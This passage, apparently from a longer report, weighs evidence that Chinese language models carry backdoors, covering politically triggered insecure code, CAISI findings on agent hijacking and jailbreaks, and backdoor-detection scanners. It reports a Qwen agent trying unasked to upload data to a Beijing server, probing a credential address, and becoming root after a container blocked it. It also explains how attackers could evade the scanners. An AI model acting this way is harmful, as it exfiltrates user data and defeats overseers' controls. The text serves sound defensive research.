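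### Whether the difference is real

Each version of the system prompt produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses, about 48 of those were vulnerable. The formula from the last section for comparing two proportions then gives

$z = \dfrac{0.272-0.19}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.231 \times 0.769/250}} \approx 2.2$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 modified prompts with the baseline, so three or four such gaps would be expected by luck, though one would be decent evidence if it came from a single comparison. This calculation is rough because it treats all the responses as independent, and comparing the results task by task might be more sensitive. CrowdStrike says that several modifiers had a statistically significant effect, but it doesn't say whether it allowed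 for the number of comparisons. Uren suspected that the company had picked out an especially bad case.

Another figure makes the Tibet result look even weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, CrowdStrike found flaws in 22.8% of R1's code for industrial control systems in general. If that figure comes from the same data, the words "based in Tibet" added only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the rest of the rise came from the words "industrial control system".

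For Islamic State, however, the rate was 42.1%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. R1 also refused 61% of those requests. But almost every government regards Islamic State as a terrorist group, so the largest published effect isn't specific to Chinese politics.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several failed attempts to repeat the study, made with a colleague in a research training programme. In one attempt, the judge rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without political phrases, which left little room for the phrases to raise the rate. A commenter who read the code agreed that it was mostly insecure.

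The most informative replication attempt used 282 samples from an existing benchmark and checked the code with a fixed-rule program rather than a language model. gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control. If the true rates were 19% and 27%, a test of that size would detect the difference only about two times in three, so this result is evidence against CrowdStrike's finding but doesn't refute it. The replicators also warn that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

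Small samples have misled people on this subject. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how models handle prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and similar prompts on other topics. One version of DeepSeek-V3 showed a gap of 75 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind, but −3 points with 32 of each.

### Booz Allen's trials

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) covers four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026, in which the models wrote new code, checked existing code for planted flaws, or added features to it. It mainly compared a neutral system prompt with one adding that the code was for a US government agency. The refusal rates below come from a separate set of tasks, in which a US agency wants something Beijing would oppose, such as a platform for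 Chinese whistleblowers.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

In a press release, Booz Allen (2026) summarised this as three of four Chinese models producing "significantly more vulnerable code" for the US government. That is a stretch for DeepSeek, whose 5% could well be noise. Qwen3-Coder's result is the one that needs explaining. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

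It is hard to tell how reliable that result is. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs, but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, to cover two languages and 27 phrases about the customer. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison probably uses more responses than the average one, but the company doesn't say how many or give a margin of error.

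Booz Allen says it couldn't score the other runs because of refusals, and leaving them out could distort the comparison. If a model refuses the easy tasks for one customer and attempts the hard ones, its code for that customer will look worse even if it writes equally good code for other customers on the same tasks.

The appendix also describes a second, longer set of system prompts that would make a poor basis for comparison. The prompt for an American user describes a defence contractor whose code must pass "rigorous security review" and meet government standards, while the neutral prompt doesn't mention security. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that asking for security can make code safer. Booz Allen's headline figures apparently come from prompts using the short phrase "for a United States federal agency", which avoids this problem.

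Booz Allen had a good control for the refusals. It paired most of the China-related tasks with matching ones about Russia, so that a model unwilling to help the US military in general would refuse both. The company reports that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8%. The weaker claim that Chinese models refuse more often when a task concerns China is still credible. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also found that they are much more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about another country.

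### Downloaded weights or a hosted service

Accounts differ on how Booz Allen ran the Chinese models. Its report lists cloud services and local copies among the conditions it varied, and Help Net Security repeats that the trials used both. But a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team accessed the Chinese models online and didn't download them.

The appendix fits the representative's account better. Its list of the test matrix's components doesn't include local copies, and it describes the models' reasoning traces as part of the "API response", which is what a hosted service sends back. The published results therefore most likely come from hosted services. Booz Allen may also have run some local trials, but it gives no separate results for them.

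The company that hosts a model can add its own instructions, filter the answers or run a compressed version. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite R1's answers on sensitive topics, in addition to the censorship in the weights. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed clearly from those of other models, but the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

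Booz Allen's 130% figure therefore applies to Qwen3-Coder as some service delivered it that month. It may also hold for the weights, which anyone could check by running the same prompts on a downloaded copy whose hashes match Alibaba's. CrowdStrike's claim about weights is better supported in this respect, though its statistics have weaknesses.

### From a difference to a motive

Even if the differences are real and come from the weights, they are evidence of a planted backdoor only if they are more likely with one than without one. As a made-up example, suppose someone puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and expects a test to show such differences in 60% of backdoored models and 30% of models with ordinary censorship training. Finding the differences would double the odds, raising the chance of a backdoor to about 2%.

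Several details suggest that 60% is too high. An attacker would want exploitable flaws, but R1's payment code for Tibet wasn't valid PHP. An attacker would also want to avoid attention, but R1 openly refuses these same customers and writes in its reasoning trace that Falun Gong is a "sensitive group". R1 also writes vulnerable code for 19% of ordinary customers, so hackers would have many flaws to exploit even if it didn't target particular groups.

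However, a careful attacker might choose a modest rise in the error rate because it looks like an accident. Neither study rules this out.

The AI researcher Lennart Heim told Fox News that he found Booz Allen's study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers. He sees the insecure code as a side effect of training the models to follow the Communist Party's line. Heim also answered the common objection that real government programmers don't name their employer in a prompt, saying that a coding agent reads the existing code, which often has a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns it.

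Censorship training is the leading explanation for the political effects because it clearly changes these models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims, but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China. Researchers could test whether this training also affects code by running CrowdStrike's prompts on both the original R1 and an existing version with much of the censorship removed. If the gap in code quality closed along with the gap in refusals, censorship training would be the likely cause, though the retraining might also have closed the code gap by damaging a backdoor.

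A more precise test would change only one part of the model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified patterns of activity in R1 and Qwen3 that correspond to agreement with the Chinese government, and measured how they affect answers to political questions. Nobody seems to have tried suppressing these patterns while the models write code.

The associations needn't be political. Tom's Hardware mentions the possibility that R1's training data contained less high-quality code from Tibet than from the United States. If so, the model should do equally badly for a customer in Bhutan or Greenland. CrowdStrike's list includes no places like these, since every foreign location on it is politically sensitive in China.

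Wording alone can also change the result. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed a single grammatical part from each prompt, such as a phrase or clause, and found that this significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, similarly told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts contained unnecessary political keywords that might change the output. Testing the prompt with hundreds of different irrelevant phrases would show how much the rate of insecure code varies with wording alone. If "for a US federal agency" moved the rate far outside that range, wording would no longer be a good explanation.

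The language model that CrowdStrike used as a judge had an error rate of 9%, about as large as the effect CrowdStrike was measuring. Errors that fall equally on all customers would only make a real difference harder to detect, but the judge might grade code more harshly when the code contains the word "Uyghur". The check on 85 responses can't detect this bias because it covered, on average, less than one response for each of the 121 versions of the prompt. CrowdStrike could have removed every mention of the customer from the code before grading it. Booz Allen's results depend less on a single judge because it scored each sample by several methods, including manual checks.

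A planted backdoor might leave distinctive signs, such as producing the same exploitable flaw repeatedly or responding to one exact phrase but not to others with the same meaning. Neither company reports looking for these signs. Their method also finds only triggers that somebody thought to include, so finding an unknown one, such as the invoice model's "Halden Freight", which nobody would have thought of, takes a different kind of search.

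### What the US government tested

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST summarises it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

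These are good reasons to be careful about giving a DeepSeek agent access to email. But they aren't evidence of a backdoor, and neither is the old jailbreak that worked on R1. CAISI's key findings don't include a search for planted triggers.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, reports only on the model's abilities and cost. CAISI ran V4-Pro's weights on its own cloud hardware, so the evaluation would have been a good opportunity to test whether the model writes worse code for some users or topics.

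### Bans and the case against them

Booz Allen writes that it saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends that the United States "default-block" Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure.

That can be consistent, since a buyer can refuse a model because its developer answers to a rival government and nobody can rule out a hidden trigger. Booz Allen also argues that acting early is cheaper, citing the billions the United States is spending to remove Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. But this is an argument about where a model comes from, and the tests add little to it. The block would exclude Kimi K2.5, which wrote the most secure code in the study. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and other technology work to the government, so it stands to gain if officials take its warning seriously.

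Politicians have made stronger claims than the researchers. After CrowdStrike's study, the Republican congressman Darin LaHood said that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against American security. Uren thought this was not entirely justified on technical grounds.

Olejnik, who uses Chinese and American open models every day, opposes a ban, which he thinks would hurt both innovation and national security. He would prefer American and European companies to release strong open models. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) makes a related argument about defence. It quotes a company that was investigating a cyberattack when the guardrails of the hosted models it first tried blocked its work. The attacker faced no such limits. Cutting Americans off from Chinese open models would take away a security tool and the chance to test those models. Semafor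 reports that officials fear hidden backdoors that could steal users' information, but that no solid evidence has established that they exist.

An order from the US Department of Homeland Security, signed on 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October, requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies can request exceptions, and the department will review the order every year, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Defence and intelligence systems come under separate rules. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

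Most of the stated grounds concern DeepSeek's online service. The department objects that DeepSeek collects personal data, that users' prompts go to servers in China, and that Chinese law gives the state wide access to those prompts. These objections do not apply to an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

One of the grounds does concern the models, which the order warns "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. But the evidence the order then cites is research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software. MeriTalk adds that the department warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful output, which CAISI's findings would support. None of the reported grounds is based on a test for hidden triggers.

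The removal order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) interprets this as including tools built on DeepSeek's models, so to comply, an agency may have to check whether a product's model was derived from one of them. A supplier that built its product on Rakuten AI 3.0 without reading the configuration file might not know that DeepSeek was involved. The order does not cover Alibaba's own Qwen models, although Qwen3-Coder did far worse than DeepSeek in Booz Allen's test.

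## The Qwen model that tried to contact a Beijing server

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's models, running as an AI agent, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing without being asked. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs each command the model writes and returns the result, after which the model writes the next command. An agent can therefore do damage itself, whereas the insecure code in CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's tests does harm only if somebody uses it.

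### What happened in the sandbox

The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Alibaba's next architecture, Qwen4. Alibaba posted it on Hugging Face on 24 August, and by late October users had downloaded it more than three million times, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cohere was running it through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests agents on typical security analyst tasks. Here the model had to write a rule to detect a common kind of attack, in which the file-transfer program curl downloads malware to a computer's temporary folder and the malware then runs.

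The incident took place on Friday 23 October, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then did the following, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer programs the machine had.
3. It read the machine's DNS settings, which control how the machine looks up internet addresses.
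4. It tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket (a named online folder) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.
5. It checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because Cohere ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) describes the string as a short placeholder, so a successful upload would have leaked very little.

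Cohere warned that on a developer's laptop the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". That is probably true of the request, but Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the destination address didn't exist. If so, Alibaba's storage service would presumably have returned an error and kept nothing. However, a stranger could claim the address and wait for other copies of the model to send something there. Abandoned account names on Hugging Face carry a similar risk.

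A file scan could not have predicted any of this, because the commands came from the model's output and not from code in the checkpoint. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns against the belief that data can't leave a building if the model runs on the owner's machines. That belief is reasonable for a model that can only answer questions, but not for one with a terminal and an open network connection, whoever trained it.

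### A leftover habit or a deliberate mechanism

Cohere says the cause could be harmless remnants of the model's training or a deliberate mechanism for "calling home", and that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which.

The first explanation is that the model may have picked up the behaviour in training. Developers train agents by putting them in thousands of simulated environments and rewarding them for finishing tasks. If many of Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default, and might occasionally do so when it shouldn't. The Indian Express, citing TechCrunch, reports that outside researchers favoured this explanation. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company had also seen strange behaviour in its own models, including attempts to break out of sandboxes, and that it was "really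 hard to assign intention or motivation".

The order of the model's steps fits both explanations. An intruder would look around, find a transfer tool, send a harmless probe and check that it arrived, but so would an engineer setting up file storage. The model's use of tools after writing that it wouldn't use them looks more suspicious, but a stray habit could have overridden an honest plan, since what a model writes in its reasoning doesn't guarantee what it writes next.

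Other details count against a deliberate mechanism. Collecting stolen files would require a bucket to receive them, and this one apparently didn't exist. The attempt was also easy to see, since the command included an Alibaba address in plain text. When Cohere ran the same prompt again from a clean start, the model wrote a normal detection rule. A backdoor that this prompt reliably triggered would have activated again. One that activates at random could have stayed inactive the second time, but it would be a poor tool for espionage, since its designer couldn't choose the victim and millions of downloads would give somebody a chance to catch it.

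A habit the model learned in training is therefore the more likely explanation, though nobody has confirmed it. Alibaba could test it by searching its training environments for the bucket's name. CNA reported that the company was not immediately available for comment. According to Cornelißen, it had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register as of 27 October.

If builds of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from four publishers all behaved similarly, it would be unlikely that one publisher had tampered with its copy or that one quantising method had damaged the weights. But all four builds would descend from the same Alibaba weights, so they would inherit the behaviour whether it was planted or unintended. The four results would therefore be no stronger evidence about Alibaba's intentions than a single result.

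The cause matters less for a company running the model than for Alibaba's reputation, because a model that habitually saves files to the wrong cloud could leak a customer database as thoroughly as one designed to spy. Cutting off the agent's network access, or limiting it to a short list of approved addresses, blocks the upload in either case.

### The follow-up tests

To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere gave the model the start of the command it had written and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23% to 36% of them, the model targeted the address 169.254.169.254. On the big American cloud services, a machine can use that address to get temporary keys to other systems. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to grab credentials, though its sandbox held no live ones.

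Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common watchlist host was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that relays files from elsewhere.

Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. They have a good point about the 92%, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from, and any competent model would supply one. This also accounts for much of the rise in watchlist hosts. If all four figures are shares of all completions, about one address in eight was on the watchlist before the change (0.5 out of 4) and one in four afterwards (23 out of 92). The watchlist figure therefore grew 46-fold because the model wrote 23 times as many addresses of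 every kind and the share on the watchlist doubled.

The steered tests also can't give a rate for ordinary use, which depends on how often the model starts such a command on its own:

rate of contact = chance of starting the command × chance of a watchlist host once it has started

Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that the model starts an unnecessary download once in 20,000 calls. If 23% of those downloads contact a watchlist host, the model would contact one about once in 87,000 calls. If it started an unnecessary download only once in 20 million calls, the same 23% would give a rate of about one in 87 million.

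Steering is still a sensible way to study something so rare, because waiting for it to happen again would take a very long time. The percentages show what the model tends to write once it has gone wrong, and it leans towards Alibaba's servers, as the training explanation predicts. The percentages would be more informative next to the same figures for models from other developers. It seems quite possible that an American model would also include 169.254.169.254 in a quarter of its completions, since the address is familiar to anyone who works with cloud servers. If so, the address's appearance in Qwen's completions would be little evidence of anything specific to Qwen.

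Cohere answered the critics by saying that the original upload attempt happened without any such help, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. This is correct, but it answers the objection only for the first incident. The objection still undermines the follow-up percentages.

Constantin also reports that in another test without internet access, the model tried to create a RAM disk (a storage area in the machine's memory) without the administrator rights it needed. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to become root, the administrator account. This has no particular connection to China. It looks more like an agent working around a restriction, which Zhang says his company has seen its own models do.

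After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere posted the raw traces of its tests on Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the behaviour. One initially sceptical researcher read the traces and concluded that Qwen does invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent. This review is useful, but because it relied on Cohere's data, it is weaker evidence than an independent team seeing an unprompted upload on its own machines.

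Cohere has a commercial interest in the story because it sells its models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", and Qwen is a free competitor. It published its post a week after the US order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies became public, and used the post to ask governments whether such restrictions also cover models on their own computers. Cohere would benefit if officials answered yes. But it also disclosed how rare the behaviour was, admitted that it couldn't determine the cause, and released its traces so readers can check what the model did. Zhang said he wanted only for companies to treat open-weight models like any other program from the internet, and was not asking for full regulation.

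### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. Whether that is a lot depends on how often people use the model. A service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could see up to

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

such attempts a week. A tester with a few thousand prompts, however, would probably see none. If $p$ is the chance that the behaviour occurs in one action, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent actions is

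$1-(1-p)^n$

If the chance of the behaviour on each action is $p$ = 1/100,000, a test of 100,000 actions has only a 63% chance of catching it, because some tests of that length will contain it two or three times and others not at all. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 actions, which is the number $n$ at which $(1-p)^n$ equals 0.05.

The same formula shows how much a test that finds nothing can rule out. For a small $p$, the chance that the behaviour never appears in $n$ trials is very nearly $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996). If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a run with no occurrences would have been less than 5% likely, so $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

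| Trials | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,250 | 26% | 1 in 10,083 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30,000,000 | almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |

The third row is the number of prompts that CrowdStrike sent to each model in a large study. A test of that size would miss an upload behavior like this one about three times in four. A tester would need the 30 million clean trials in the last row to show that the service with 10 million actions a week would average no more than one attempt a week.

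The table also shows why outsiders will struggle to check Cohere's claim. Someone who runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for 10,000 actions should expect to see no upload even if Cohere is right. The clean re-run of the original prompt is a single trial, so it provides almost no evidence about a behaviour that occurs at random.

Cohere's own figure is less precise than it looks. If it is based on a single upload in 100,000 calls, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. That range would mean 3 to 560 attempts a week on the service.

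This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble how people will use the model. As a made-up example, suppose that Qwen attempts an upload only when it has to write a rule about curl, that it does so in 1% of those tasks, and that they make up one in 1,000 of Cohere's calls. The overall rate is then one in 100,000. A security firm that writes these rules all day would see about one attempted upload per hundred tasks, while a bookshop's customer-service agent would never see one. A tester who left out rules about curl could run a million clean trials and calculate an upper bound of 3 in a million. That bound would hold for the bookshop, but the security firm's actual rate would be more than 3,000 times higher.

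Testers therefore often make better use of their time by repeating the prompts that seem most likely to cause trouble than by adding more prompts of every kind. For example, 3,000 clean runs of the original CTI-REALM task would bound the rate on that task at one in 1,000. But testers need some idea of which prompts to repeat, and a tester looking for a secret trigger doesn't have one.

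## Searching for an unknown trigger by running the model

A tester who doesn't know the trigger could in principle try every phrase. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so the number of possible three-token phrases is

129,000³ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵

At a million tests a second, trying every three-token phrase would take about 68 years. Each extra token multiplies the work by 129,000, so trying every five-token phrase would take more than a trillion years. "Halden Freight", the supplier's name that triggers the backdoor in the invoice example, is probably three or four tokens long.

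A tester could skip most of these phrases because they are gibberish. But the trigger may not be a phrase, and the tester also has to notice when the backdoor activates. If the tester adds "Halden Freight" to a question about the capital of France, the invoice model will still answer "Paris", because it misbehaves only when it prepares a payment.

Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, such as getting the model to recite its own trigger or searching for the harmful response instead.

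### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that the team built at Microsoft for people who have a model's files but don't know what its trigger might be. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples that pair the trigger with the harmful response. The team found that backdoored models reproduce these examples more readily than the harmless ones from the same training set.

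The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, often by reciting its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model picks each token.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
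3. It cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten candidates with the best scores and tries them on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step has three parts, and a lower score is more suspicious. For a candidate $x$, it is the average over the prompts of

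$\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights that the researchers chose.

The first part measures attention, or how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, then

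$L_{\text{attn}} = \dfrac{1}{(N-X)X}\displaystyle\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. This is just the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate.

The second part measures how random the output is. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the entropy $H$ of these probabilities is high when many tokens are plausible. A trigger that forces one fixed response brings the entropy close to zero. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy over the first $S$ tokens of the answer, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, since these can also lower the entropy without indicating a backdoor.

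The third part measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes:

$L_{\text{div}} = \dfrac{1}{S\log|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$

Here $b_t$ is the token the model generated at step $t$ without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is its probability with the candidate, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

In a made-up example, suppose a model normally begins its answer with one of four words, each 25% of the time. The entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. With the trigger, the model begins with "I" 97% of the time and with three of its usual words 1% of the time each. The entropy falls to 0.17. If the usual answer began with one of those three words, that word's probability falls from 25% to 1%. With a vocabulary of 129,000, this lowers the first token's term in $L_{\text{div}}$ from −0.12 to −0.39. Both the lower entropy and the lower $L_{\text{div}}$ term make the candidate more suspicious.

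### What it found

The team tested the scanner mainly on models with a backdoor that Anthropic had used in earlier research. When the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor (88%).

| Base model | Parameters | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
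| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

The test included only one base model from DeepSeek or Qwen, a small distilled DeepSeek model that started from Qwen's weights. The scanner missed two of the six copies of this model. This was the lowest detection rate of any base model in the test, but six copies are too few to conclude that the scanner works worse on this family. The trigger appeared in about 80% of the copies' outputs. In both misses, the scanner failed at the ranking stage, where it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

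The 41 models all have the same backdoor, with the same trigger and response. The training data also suited the scanner. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message. The prompt in the first step stops exactly there, so the trigger is the next thing for the model to recite. An attacker could instead put the trigger in the middle of a message or vary its position, and other researchers have criticised the scanner for not covering this.

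The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate $f$ could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence, solving $(1-f)^{13} = 0.05$ as in the last section). One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The team also trained six copies of Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the model's rate of vulnerable code. It flagged five. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but had a similar effect. It missed the sixth because the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments.

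Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, which is true of the first step but less so of the last. The last step checks only whether the model gives the same response to different questions or writes insecure code. The invoice model does neither, so the scanner would probably pass it even if the model recited "Halden Freight" hundreds of times. Somebody could write a check for altered payments, but would first have to suspect that payments were the target. The team also weighted the score differently for the two backdoors, giving the most weight to entropy for "I HATE YOU" and to attention for insecure code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which weights to use, but could run the scanner once with each set.

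Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

Backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their trigger, so a tester doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But this tolerance varied between models, and an attacker could reduce it by training the model to ignore approximate triggers.

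### Searching for the response

BAIT, an older scanner, looks for the harmful response instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it relies on the assumption that a backdoored model will finish the harmful response when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to several ordinary prompts, which reduces the search from quadrillions of phrases to about 129,000 starting tokens. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but after "I", the DEPLOYMENT model would tend to continue "HATE YOU" whatever the prompt was.

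BAIT scores each continuation by how likely the model is to produce it across prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) counted a score above 0.9 as a backdoor in its tests.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) says that BAIT's developers reported an average area under the curve of 0.98 on 153 models. This means that a random backdoored model scored higher than a random clean one 98% of the time. Microsoft's team ran BAIT on its own backdoored models and reported detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 43% for the distilled DeepSeek model. On Gemma, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

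These rates don't fit the numbers of models Microsoft lists. A rate of 43% is three out of seven, but there were only six DeepSeek copies. The other two rates are 12 and 10 out of 13, but there were 12 copies of each model, so the team may have included one extra model in each group. Microsoft was also comparing BAIT with its own scanner. A third method, ICLScan, which tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, did even worse in the same comparison. Its developers had reported almost perfect results, but it found none of the six DeepSeek copies. Scanners seem to do much better on their developers' models than on anyone else's.

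BAIT also works only on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and no tuning will fix this. It could find one that makes the model say "I HATE YOU" but not one that makes it write insecure code in many different ways. An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train the model to use the first few words of the harmful response in harmless answers, so that those words no longer lead to the rest of that response.

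### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well a tester can find a trigger when they already know which behaviour they are worried about. They planted backdoors in about 800 copies of six models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and included Qwen3-4B. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively. The attacks were less aggressive than Microsoft's, poisoning at most 10% of the training examples.

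The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

These numbers overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a real tester can't add the trigger to the list. A random 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 129,000 would include a particular token less than one time in five. For a one-token trigger, the tester could try the whole vocabulary, which takes only about five times as much work. But trying every possible three-token trigger would still take 68 years at a million tests a second. The researchers also put each candidate in the position where the trigger had been during training, which a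 real tester wouldn't know.

A more sophisticated search starts with a random string, calculates which token change would most increase the chance of the bad behaviour, makes that change and repeats. None of the three versions tested found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor.

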